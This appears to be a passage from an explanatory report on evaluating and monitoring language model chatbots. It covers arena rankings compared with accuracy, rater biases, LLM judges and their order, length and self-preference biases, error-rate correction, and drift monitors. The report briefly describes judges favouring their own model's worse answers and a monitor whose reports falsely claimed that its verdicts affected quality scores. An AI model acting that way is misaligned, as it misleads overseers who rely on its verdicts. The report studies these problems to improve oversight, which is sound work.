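| Claude Fable 5.2 | 22 November 2026 | 8th (1,502 points) | Highest accuracy, 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 April 2026 | 7th | Highest accuracy at the time, 57%, but a hallucination rate of about 86% |

Arena (2026) had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models by that November date. The 25-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon in first place and Claude Fable 5.2 in eighth means that voters would prefer Gemini only about 54% of the time. Their preference could reflect Gemini's caution, its style or something else.

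*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* presents GPT-5.5 as evidence that objective tests and human preferences are diverging. The model was the most accurate but ranked only seventh with voters. Voters may fail to reward knowledge, or they may have been right to mark the model down, since its accuracy of 57% and net score of 20 imply about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. The ranking does not show that they noticed these errors.

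Most visitors do not ask expert questions, and a model's settings can differ between the two tests. A difference in rank is therefore a reason to look at individual answers, not evidence that one of the tests is wrong. A hospital that wants correct drug information should give the factual results much more weight than the votes.

### Signs and remedies

Each of these errors leaves a trace that a study can look for:

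| Error | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting a confident tone | Raters miss more planted errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones | Ask raters to note a source for each important claim |
| Accepting a polished argument | Approval rises after an update, but accuracy on questions with known answers does not | Use experts and give them time to check |
| Rewarding flattery | The person who asked rates the answer higher than outsiders do | Add outside raters, and submit the same dispute from the other person's side |
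| Rewarding length and formatting | Longer answers keep winning although they are no more accurate | Score truth and style separately |
| Letting one impression affect every score | Raters find factual errors in answers whose only fault is irrelevance | Give different criteria to different raters |
| Choosing the luckiest version | The score falls when new people rate the same version | Report only the new ratings |

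The most direct check is to plant errors. Suppose the hospital takes 40 correct answers, puts one dangerous mistake into each, words 20 of them cautiously and 20 assertively, and mixes them with real answers. If the nurses catch 18 of the mistakes in the cautious answers and 10 in the assertive ones (invented figures), a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so tone is affecting their verdicts.

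The nurses also missed 12 of the 40 planted errors, or 30%. If they found errors in 3% of the real answers, the true rate is probably nearer 4.3% (3/0.7), assuming they raised no false alarms. With only 40 planted errors, the share they catch could be from 55% to 82%, so the true rate could be between 3.7% and 5.5%, before allowing for chance in the 3% itself.

This assumes that the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the model's own, which is often untrue. A tenfold overdose is easier to notice than an invented but plausible exception. Wen and colleagues found the same problem in software. A probe detected faults planted in another model's programs almost perfectly, but did little better than guessing on the errors their own model had learned to make. The hospital should copy its planted mistakes from real failures wherever it can.

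Thorough checks are slow, so it makes sense to limit them to a sample. If each check takes 15 minutes, three raters would need a total of 1,140 hours to each check all 1,520 answers in the earlier example. One pharmacist could check a random 200 in 50 hours and compare the results with the nurses' quicker verdicts. If the pharmacist finds many errors that all the nurses passed, adding a fourth nurse would help little.

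Expertise is not enough without time, as the experienced readers given three minutes per passage showed. Scoring accuracy separately also does not help raters who cannot check the facts. *Style Over Substance* reports that separate scores for several qualities improved the judgements of language models, particularly of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers. Hosking and colleagues recommend using a trained pool of raters with an incentive to judge correctly, or carefully combining the verdicts of several raters.

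### Where human judgement is the right standard

None of these studies shows that people are worse judges than software. In the reading task, Wen and colleagues used the judgements of three to five people with no time limit as the ground truth, so the experiment compared hurried human judgement with careful human judgement.

Human judgment is the best available standard for some questions, such as whether an explanation is clear to the people who have to understand it or whether a condolence letter sounds sincere to its readers. Arena's votes are good evidence of what its visitors like, but they should not be treated as evidence of what is true.

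People can also notice a fault that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI's testers could not name the problem with GPT-4o, but their unease was the only warning before release. Asking the testers what felt wrong and writing a test for it would have been a useful next step.

The hospital can often replace an opinion with an observation. Patients are the best judges of whether the chatbot's advice about fasting before an operation felt clear, but a patient may find it clear and still remember the wrong number of hours. The hospital could catch this error by asking each patient when they plan to stop eating.

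## Using a model as judge and correcting its errors

A hospital that can't pay people to read 10,000 chatbot answers can have a language model judge them instead. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared several setups, and the one that agreed best with people cost about $0.001 per verdict, or $10 for all 10,000. But model judges share some of human raters' weaknesses. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that they give higher scores to a confident tone even when the content is wrong, as the hurried crowd workers did. The hospital therefore needs to know how often its judge is wrong before it relies on the verdicts.

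### Setting up a judge

1. Write a rubric that asks one question at a time, such as "Does the answer give a fasting time that differs from the hospital's instructions?" Include scored examples, as for human raters.
2. Give the judge the hospital's instructions, or a reference answer if one exists. Without them, the judge can only compare the chatbot's answer with what it learned in training.
3. If the judge has to choose between two answers, run every pair in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording contradictory verdicts as a tie.
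4. Have people label a random sample of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Use part of the sample to improve the rubric and hold the rest back, because a judge looks better on the examples used to tune it.
5. On the part held back, calculate the share of bad answers that the judge flags and the share of good answers that it passes.
6. Fix the judge's model version, prompt and settings, then run it on the remaining answers. After any later change, repeat step 5.

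Overall agreement cannot replace the two rates in step 5. If 3% of the answers are unsafe, a judge that passes every answer agrees with people 97% of the time but catches none of the unsafe ones.

### From MT-Bench to current judges

In 2023, researchers published MT-Bench, a test in which people and models choose the better of two conversations with a chatbot. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, the MT-Bench results supported using model judges to compare two answers more than to score a single answer. The results did not establish that model judges are reliable in every field.

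Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness. The table shows six of them. Agreement excludes pairs that people called a tie, so guessing would score about 50%. The last column shows how far each judge's rate of picking the first answer was from 50% on MT-Bench, when it saw every pair in both orders.

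| Judge | Released | Agreement on MT-Bench (preference) | Agreement on JudgeBench (correctness) | Order bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 5.7 points |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 4.5 points |
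| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 81.0% | 64.5% | 19.2 points |

JudgeBench separates these judges clearly, but MT-Bench barely does, probably because people disagree about which conversation is better and no judge can match all of them. A hospital that wants a judge to spot wrong doses would learn little from a high score on MT-Bench, where Llama 3.3 70B did about as well as the best models.

The researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those two might do better in normal use. Newer models have also replaced most of the judges in the table.

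### Agreement with experts in GDPval

GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, with a human professional's, without being told which is which. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that each comparison took more than an hour on average, so they also built an automated grader based on GPT-5.

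Agreement between two graders counted as 100% if they gave the same verdict, 0% if they gave opposite verdicts, and 50% if only one declared a tie. Agreement averaged 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between the automated grader and an expert.

The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that declared every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Above that baseline, the automated grader achieved about three quarters of the experts' agreement (15.7 points out of 20.8). It also agreed less with experts when grading OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to the tendency of models to favour their own answers. They left out 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader could not grade them reliably, and they do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

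### The Alternative Annotator Test

The GDPval figures do not settle whether the grader is good enough to replace an expert. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for that decision. It requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 examples. With three nurses, it works as follows:

1. Leave out nurse A. For each answer, check how well A's verdict matches those of the other two nurses, and how well the judge's verdict matches them.
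2. Calculate the share of answers on which the judge matches the others at least as well as A does, and the share on which A matches them at least as well as the judge does.
3. Subtract an allowance from A's share, because people cost more than software. The researchers use 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for other skilled raters and 10 for crowd workers. The judge beats A if its own share is significantly higher than the result.
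4. Do the same for the other nurses, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

In an invented example with 100 answers, the judge matches the other nurses better than A does on six answers, A matches them better on ten, and the two do equally well on 84. The judge therefore does at least as well as A on 90% of the answers, and A does at least as well as the judge on 94%. The judge passes easily with an allowance of 20 points (t = −4.0) but does not pass with 10 points (t = −1.5). A judge that passes may therefore still be somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

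Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten sets of human labels. On nine of the sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Success varied even within a task. For images of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape features.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to studies in which different people label different examples. It replaces one of the human labels on each example with the judge's and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than an acceptable amount. About 100 examples often sufficed. Models passed in about half of the cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

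Neither version compares the judge with the truth, so a judge that shares the nurses' mistakes can pass the test. The original test can also be far too easy when errors are rare. If the three nurses all flag the same three answers out of 100, a judge that flags nothing still agrees with them on the other 97 and beats every nurse, even with an allowance of only 10 points. Calderon and colleagues offer a modification for unbalanced labels, but the hospital should still check what share of unsafe answers its judge catches.

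### Order, length and self-preference

Order effects have weakened, though not in every judge. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges changed their verdict on 25% to 50% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. Their own test of 16 judges found a median rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. The studies used different pairs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In the table above, GPT-5.4 has a larger order bias than GPT-4o, which is almost two years older.

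Running the judge again in the same order does not reveal order bias. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but the strongest order bias of all 21 judges. Asking the judge to ignore the order does not reliably remove the bias. CIP's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes one setup in which such an instruction increased the preference for the second answer by more than five percentage points. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of runs but does not rely on the judge following an instruction.

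Queen and Zou retested older findings and found that the preference for longer answers has also weakened. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is surprisingly low because longer answers are often more complete, so even a fair judge should favour them slightly. Soumik tested length more directly by including answers padded with filler. Llama and two Gemini models preferred the longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges chose it at least 88% of the time.

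Judges that also look at images may be more sensitive to length. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that a wordier version of the same answer swayed them more easily than a change of order did.

Formatting may now bias judges more than order or length does. On Soumik's scale, where zero means no bias, formatting scored between 0.10 and 0.76 and order at most 0.04. The judges mostly preferred text with formatting such as headings and bullet points to plain prose. A hospital can reduce this effect by removing the formatting before giving the answers to the judge, unless it also wants to assess layout.

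The same retest found that judges increasingly favour their own answers or those of related models, a bias called self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Self-preference is sometimes justified, because a capable model may have written the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) separated justified from harmful self-preference by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers. Much of the self-preference in capable models was justified. The harmful kind, in which a judge prefers its own worse answer, was most common on questions the judge answered badly. This is a serious weakness in a judge meant to catch errors,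 because it is most likely to approve its own model's mistakes on the questions where that model makes the most.

A judge's bias towards its own model family can be small. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found only a slight bias when judges compared stories. A hospital should choose a judge from a different developer than its chatbot's and compare the judge's preferences with people's. If a judge prefers its own model's answers in 60% of pairs and people prefer them in 55%, only the extra five percentage points suggest bias.

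### Correcting the error rate

Even a judge without any of these biases makes mistakes, and the hospital can correct for them if it knows how common they are. Suppose its judge catches 85% of unsafe answers and passes 95% of safe ones, so 5% of the safe answers cause false alarms. If e is the true error rate, the judge flags a share

f = 0.85e + 0.05(1 − e)

of all answers. If it flags 8%, then

e = (f − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 3.75%

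The observed rate is more than twice the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the same correction for the share of correct answers and trace it to a formula from 1978. They also show that whether the observed rate is too high or too low depends on the true rate. This judge overstates the error rate when the true rate is below 25%, because false alarms then outnumber missed errors, and understates it when the true rate is above 25%.

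The correction fixes the overall rate but not the individual verdicts. Suppose only 1% of 10,000 answers are unsafe. The judge catches 85 of the 100 unsafe answers and also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 85 of its 580 flags, or about 15%, are correct. People can check 580 answers much faster than 10,000, but the hospital should not discipline anyone or rewrite an answer because of a flag that nobody has checked. The 15 unsafe answers the judge missed will stay in use.

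Uncertainty in the two rates used for the correction limits how precise the corrected rate can be. If the hospital estimated them from 100 unsafe and 200 safe answers, the 95% margin around 3.75% is about ±3.7 points, even with 10,000 judge verdicts. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, so having people label 2,000 safe answers instead of 200 would shrink the margin to about ±1.4 points.

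But if people labelled 2,100 random answers and ignored the judge, the margin would be about ±0.8 points. At this low error rate, the judge saves no human work the first time. Using it becomes worthwhile if the hospital can reuse the two rates for later batches, or if the judge raises far fewer false alarms. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone, and suggest starting with about ten labelled answers of each kind to decide which kind needs more.

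Reusing the rates for a different chatbot is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that sharing them across models needs a justification. For example, a judge might flag 8% of each of two chatbots' answers, with false alarms on 5% of the safe answers from both. If it catches 85% of the first chatbot's errors but only 60% of the second's, the true error rates are 3.75% and about 5.5%, even though the uncorrected scores are equal.

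### Combining human and judge labels

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a small set of human labels with a large set of judge labels. It compares the two on a random sample, then uses the judge's verdicts on all the answers to adjust for an unusual sample:

estimate = human error rate in the sample + w × (share the judge flags overall − share it flags in the sample)

In the basic version, the weight w is 1. Suppose nurses label 500 of the 10,000 answers and find 21 unsafe ones, or 4.2%. The judge flags 9% of this sample but 8% of all the answers, so the sample probably has a higher share of unsafe answers than the full set. The basic estimate is 4.2% + (8% − 9%) = 3.2%.

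The adjustment can make the estimate less precise if the judge raises many false alarms. With a true error rate of 3.75% and the same judge as before, the nurses' 500 labels alone give a margin of about ±1.7 points, while the basic version of the adjustment gives ±2.1. A smaller weight fixes this. At w = 0.37, close to the best value here, the estimate is 3.8% and the margin is about ±1.4 points. Without the judge, the nurses would need to label about 700 answers to get the same margin. If the judge's false alarm rate were 1% instead of 5%, using the best weight with 500 labels would be as precise as using about 1,300 labels without the judge.

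This method requires a human-labelled sample that represents the answers under test. Lee and colleagues show that it can give a biased result when the sample differs from those answers, for instance if the hospital reuses labels from a period when its chatbot made more mistakes. Their own correction still works if errors become more or less common, as long as they do not become harder or easier for the judge to spot.

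### Whether this only moves the subjectivity

People still decide what counts as an error, both when they write the rubric and when they label the sample. Lee and colleagues treat the human verdicts as the truth and assume that the raters agree or have a rule for settling disputes. The corrected rate therefore estimates what those raters would have found if they had read every answer. If the nurses miss 30% of unsafe answers, as in the earlier example with planted mistakes, a corrected rate of 3.75% corresponds to a true rate of about 5.4%.

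When the judge is scored against the nurses' assessments, any error it catches that they missed counts as a false alarm, so the judge looks worse than it is. A specialist should review the cases where the judge and the nurses disagree, along with some where they agree, since both may miss the same error.

Automation therefore moves the subjectivity rather than removing it, since people still set the standard. But the subjectivity is easier to examine once it is in a written rubric and a saved sample. The hospital can change one line of the rubric, run a judge model on the same 500 labelled answers for about 50 cents, and see which verdicts change. Nurses would take days to reread those answers, and remembering some of them could influence their new verdicts.

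Researchers can measure human errors repeatedly too, so a model judge's advantage is mainly speed and cost. That advantage depends on the model staying the same. A hospital that can download the model's weights can keep the same version for years, although it then misses later improvements.

Repeated measurement is less helpful when people disagree about values. If the hospital corrected the same judge's verdicts once with nurses' labels and once with patients' labels, it might get error rates of 2% and 9%, respectively. Both figures could be accurate, and the hospital would still have to decide whose standard to use.

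## Monitoring a system in use

With a model judge, the hospital can estimate how often its chatbot gave unsafe advice in one batch of answers. The estimate may become wrong when the provider changes the model or patients start asking about a new procedure. Monitoring repeats the measurement automatically and raises an alarm when the result changes too much. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a national American sample in which only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those had no continuous check for drift.

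### Setting up a monitor

1. Choose signals, meaning numbers that software can compute repeatedly and that should move when the answers get worse. The share of answers that the judge flags is one, and the share of refusals is another. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), which is about health care, adds how often staff edit, accept or escalate the output. Important topics need their own signals. The hospital review describes a voice-based system that had a completion rate of 94% for questions about daily activities and below 10% for questions about treatments.

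2. Fix a set of test questions, and also draw a random sample of live traffic. The test questions should take the same route as patients' requests, since a fault like the ones Anthropic's evaluations missed may affect only some servers.

3. Record a baseline while the system works acceptably. Save the average and standard deviation of each signal, and the full answers. At every later check, have the judge score a batch of the saved answers again. If its verdicts on identical text change, the judge has changed, not the chatbot.

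4. Set a threshold for each signal, based on how many false alarms the staff can investigate.

5. Name the person who acts on an alarm, a deputy, and what they may switch off.

6. Audit a random sample by hand, including answers that raised no alarm.

The hospital needs both the fixed questions and the live sample because they help to locate the cause of a change:

| Fixed questions | Live sample | Likely explanation |
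|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The system has changed |
| Stable | Worse | Patients are asking different things, or the fault affects requests that the fixed questions don't cover |
| Worse | Stable | The system has changed in a way that few current patients encounter |
| Stable | Stable | Nothing has changed that these signals can detect |

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. It found that detection and alerts are largely automatic, while people still choose most of the metrics and investigate most of the causes.

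### The knowledge-graph monitor

Gupta and colleagues propose monitoring a chatbot's model by giving it a separate task, rather than by reading the chatbot's answers to its users. The model turns the day's news articles into a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as (hospital, opened in, 1926). A second program builds another graph from the same articles using dictionaries and fixed rules. Both graphs should follow an ontology, a list of permitted classes, such as "person", and properties, such as "works for". Gupta and colleagues use fresh news because the model is unlikely to have seen it in training.

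They then compute three ratios for each graph:

Class ratio = classes with at least one entity / all classes in the ontology

Property ratio = properties used in at least one fact / all properties in the ontology

Class instantiation = Σ (share of entities in a class) / 2^(depth of that class)

For example, a graph that uses 8 of 10 classes has a class ratio of 0.8. If half of its entities belong to classes at depth 1 of the hierarchy and half to classes at depth 3, its class instantiation is 0.5/2 + 0.5/8 = 0.31. A separate hallucination score measures the share of extracted entities that fail validation, for instance because they do not appear in the article.

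The anomaly score adds up the gaps between the two graphs, each with a weight w:

A = Σ w × |ratio in the model's graph − ratio in the rule-built graph|

The monitor raises an alarm when A is greater than μ + λσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of past scores and λ sets the sensitivity.

Gupta and colleagues give no values for the weights or λ, and report no anomaly scores or alarms. But they publish the ratios for nine models at three dates, so anyone can calculate a score. This is the result for Qwen with equal weights:

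| | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class ratio, rules / Qwen | 0.80 / 0.34 | 0.58 / 0.22 | 0.60 / 0.37 |
| Property ratio, rules / Qwen | 0.92 / 0.37 | 0.97 / 0.28 | 0.96 / 0.40 |
| Class instantiation, rules / Qwen | 0.09 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.16 / 0.16 |
| Anomaly score (average gap) | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Most of Qwen's apparent improvement between the first date and the third came from changes in the rule-built graph. The gap in the class ratio halved, from 0.46 to 0.23. The rule-built graph, whose ratio fell from 0.80 to 0.60, accounted for 0.20 of that narrowing, and Qwen for only 0.03. If the rule-built graph had kept its values from the first date, Qwen's score at the third would have been 0.34, almost the same as at the start.

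That doesn't prove that Qwen stayed the same, because the articles were different too. If the news mentions fewer kinds of things, both ratios should fall. The table of results also pairs each date with a different source, so nobody can separate a change in the model from a change in the news. Running a fixed set of old articles alongside the new ones would help tell them apart.

The hallucination figures are harder to use. The text gives rates of 2% to 8% for most models, while the table shows scores from 0.28 to 0.95, or 28% to 95%. According to the text, Mistral's rate fell to 0.00, but the table lists 0.29. Gupta and colleagues did not run their full validation because it needed too much computing power, and they call the scores approximations. Several of the models, including GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5, were already old when the paper appeared in September 2025.

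Even with better figures, the three ratios would measure a graph's structure, not its accuracy. If a model swapped the winner and loser of every election in the news, none of the ratios would change. Gupta and colleagues accept that structural scores can hide factual errors. They regard both graphs as "noisy sensors", so they look for lasting changes in the gap instead of treating either graph as correct. This is reasonable, but a lasting change in the rule-built graph also changes the gap, as it did for Qwen. They suggest adding a third, independent graph, which could show which of the two had changed.

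Because the threshold moves with the scores, it can miss a steady decline. If the score has risen by the same amount at every check since monitoring began, then after ten checks the newest score is less than two standard deviations above the mean of the earlier ones, so with λ = 3 the decline would never raise an alarm. The hospital should therefore keep its baseline fixed and replace it only by a deliberate decision.

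### How often a threshold gives false alarms

If nothing is wrong, checks are independent and a signal is normally distributed around its baseline, it has a 0.135% chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the average. An alarm set at that threshold therefore goes off falsely once in 741 checks on average, or about once a month if the checks are hourly. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives 370 checks for the same threshold because it counts alarms in both directions.

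| Threshold | One signal, hourly | 20 signals, hourly | One signal, daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | Every 1.8 days | Every 2.7 hours | Every 44 days |
| 3 standard deviations | Every 31 days | Every 1.6 days | Every 2 years |
| 4 standard deviations | Every 3.6 years | Every 66 days | Every 86 years |

The third column assumes that the 20 signals are independent. A dashboard with 20 hourly signals and a threshold of two standard deviations would produce about nine false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore it. Checking less often is an easy remedy if the hospital can accept finding a fault a day later.

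Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 online model services every hour for up to several months. They sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Over about 375,000 checks, a threshold of three standard deviations would have given about 500 false alarms even if the measurements had followed a normal distribution, and real signals often have more extreme values than that distribution predicts. They raised an alarm only when the measured change was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average and above a fixed minimum.

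With that rule, they found 37 suspected changes, but it is uncertain how many were real. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply to their questions, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to check whether a change lasts. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Their method needs only the text that a model returns. It looks for very short prompts where two tokens are almost tied to come first, so that the model's first word varies even at temperature zero. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time. They checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight changes. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirms that the company had replaced one of these models with an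 entirely different one.

Hourly checks with this method would cost an average of $0.52 per service per year. They can show that something has changed but not whether the answers are worse, so the hospital could use them to decide when to run its more expensive test questions. It should not rely on the four-day rule for patient safety, since a fault that lasts three days would raise no alarm.

A threshold also has to suit the sample size. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing changed. The population stability index, a common industry measure, compares how records are spread over ten bins, and by convention a value above 0.2 raises an alarm. With 50 records a day, the index gave a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records, it did so on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more it gave no false alarms. At 50 records,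 chance alone produces an average value of about 0.18.

Singh also writes that adjusting the thresholds for the number of tests greatly reduced false alarms, but the counts in the detailed tables are the same with and without the adjustment. In the same experiments, one of the five methods almost never gave a false alarm but missed nearly every change Singh introduced, so a low false alarm rate is not enough to recommend a detector. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes how to choose a threshold that limits either false alarms or missed failures, and finds that keeping misses low makes false alarms common.

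### Cumulative sums for small, lasting changes

A single threshold treats each check separately, so it is slow to pick up a small decline that never produces an extreme value. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. If z is the number of standard deviations by which the latest result exceeds the baseline, the new sum is

S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

and the monitor raises an alarm when S is greater than h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift that the user wants to detect, so k = 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. Here is an invented series with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

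| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| S | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

The alarm comes at the eighth check, although no single result reached even two standard deviations.

The statistics software company JMP publishes the average number of checks before an alarm for both methods, with alarms in either direction:

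| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Single threshold of 3 | Cumulative sum (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

To detect a shift of one standard deviation, the cumulative sum needs about 10 checks instead of 44, and it gives fewer false alarms. The 44 comes from the threshold being two standard deviations above the new average after the shift, which gives each check a 2.3% chance of crossing it, or about 1 in 44.

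Suppose the hospital's judge reads 500 random answers a day and, as in the earlier example, flags 8% of them when 3.75% are really unsafe. The share flagged each day has a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. If the share that is really unsafe rises to 5.25%, the judge flags 9.2%, which is one standard deviation more. The cumulative sum would raise an alarm after about ten days, when the sample would have included about 80 extra unsafe answers. The single threshold would raise one after about six weeks, when it would have included about 330.

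The single threshold detects sudden, large faults slightly faster, so it makes sense to run it alongside the cumulative sum. The cumulative sum also needs a more accurate baseline. If the hospital sets its baseline a quarter of a standard deviation too low, a healthy system appears to have shifted by that amount, and the average time between false alarms falls from 465 checks to 139. A baseline from 16 days of data is typically too high or too low by about that much. With 100 days, the typical error is a tenth of a standard deviation.

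Alarm settings that work for one model may fail for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a cumulative sum for detecting drifting conversations, developed on GPT-4o-mini. It was applied unchanged to two other models and detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations for the first and 1 of 18 for the second. A simple threshold on a different signal detected 11 and 16, respectively, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations. A hospital that changes models should record a new baseline and test its alarms again.

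### A monitor based on disagreement

*Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents* (Mousist, 2026) combined a cumulative sum with a signal that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. The system under test was a small model that estimates how much of a thermal satellite image shows water, cloud, land and so on. The monitor prompts the model for the same estimates in six wordings and measures how much the replies differ. As with semantic entropy, it treats disagreement as a sign of error.

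Mousist used 2,000 simulated runs on undamaged images to set a threshold that kept the chance of any false alarm during a run to 5%. In each run, the monitor tracked six estimates over 675 images. The test used 135 other images. The monitor processed them undamaged to set its baseline, then five more times with increasing stripes or blur. It stopped using an estimate once that estimate had triggered an alarm.

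The monitor raised eight alarms. In seven cases, the estimate was less accurate at the end than on undamaged images. With stripes, for example, the average error for ice and snow rose from 2.7 to 20.3 percentage points. The eighth alarm, for ice and snow with blur, switched off an estimate whose error had fallen slightly, from 2.7 to 2.5 points. The monitor also raised no alarm when the error for clouds rose from 12.8 to 15.0 points with stripes.

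| | Gupta and colleagues | Mousist |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Gap between a model-built and a rule-built graph | Disagreement among six wordings |
| Baseline | Scores so far, recalculated over time | Fixed, from undamaged images |
| Alarm rule | One score above a moving threshold | Cumulative sum above a fixed threshold |
| False alarms | No rate reported | 5% chance per run, in simulation |
| Main blind spot | Wrong facts in a normal structure | Errors that all six wordings share |

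Mousist's monitor is better tested because the reader can compare its alarms with real errors. But the test was small, with 135 overlapping images from only 15 scenes, and the monitor processed them repeatedly in the same order. Patients' questions also vary much more than requests for the composition of an image, so a chatbot would need a different way to measure disagreement.

### A monitor in daily use

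There is little evidence from real deployments. Naveed and colleagues' review includes 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 include no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate the method or tool in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence is vendors' claims.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for a small system of AI agents that Wu runs to write digests and analyses. In an earlier study, a person reading the output had found about 70% of the failures that produced no usable error message, while thousands of automatic tests passed. In one case, the system had turned captured error pages into a fluent analysis of a "platform crisis". The monitor uses five fixed rules to look for such cases. If a rule flags a text, a model judge reads it, and the monitor discards any alleged failure that the judge cannot support with an exact quotation.

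In tests on saved texts, the rules caught all six known failures, but Wu had written the rules from past failures like these. They caught none of the four failures of new kinds. They raised no false alarms on four good texts, but with so few texts the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 53%.

Wu first ran the monitor in shadow mode, in which it records verdicts without acting on them. On the first run, it misclassified a repeated star rating as filler text, an error that would have recurred every day. After Wu fixed this, the monitor ran for 26 days in shadow mode and 12 recorded days in live use without raising an alarm. Wu had set rules in advance for going live and reporting the results, and therefore describes the share of correct alarms as undefined rather than claiming there were no false alarms. Nobody found a failure during the live period that the monitor should have caught,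 so its ability to detect real failures in use remains unknown.

The monitor would have missed 16 of 24 past incidents because they left no faulty text to read, as when a server stopped without notice. It also failed silently ten times. Its test suite wrote invented failures into the real records for about two months, and on the day it went live its reports contained the false statement that its verdicts affected the quality scores. People found most of these faults by auditing the code or reading the monitor's reports critically. Wu checked that each rule still worked by switching it off and confirming that the failure it was meant to catch then got through. The hospital can run a similar check by sending a known bad answer through its monitor every week and confirming that the alarm reaches the right person.

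### Acting on an alarm

Naveed and colleagues list unclear responsibilities and alert fatigue among the common problems with monitoring. Suppose one hourly signal gives 12 false alarms a year and the chatbot really gets worse twice a year. Then only about one alarm in seven is real, so the person on duty needs a quick way to check:

1. Run the fixed questions again and have the judge score the saved answers again, to rule out chance and a change in the judge.
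2. Read about 20 of the newly flagged answers.
3. If the problem is real, switch off the affected topic and give patients a telephone number instead. Go back to the previous model version if the provider still offers it.
4. Use the saved conversations to find patients who may have received bad advice, and contact them.
5. Add the failed questions to the test set.

A single confirmed answer that could seriously harm a patient should lead straight to step 3, whatever the statistics show.

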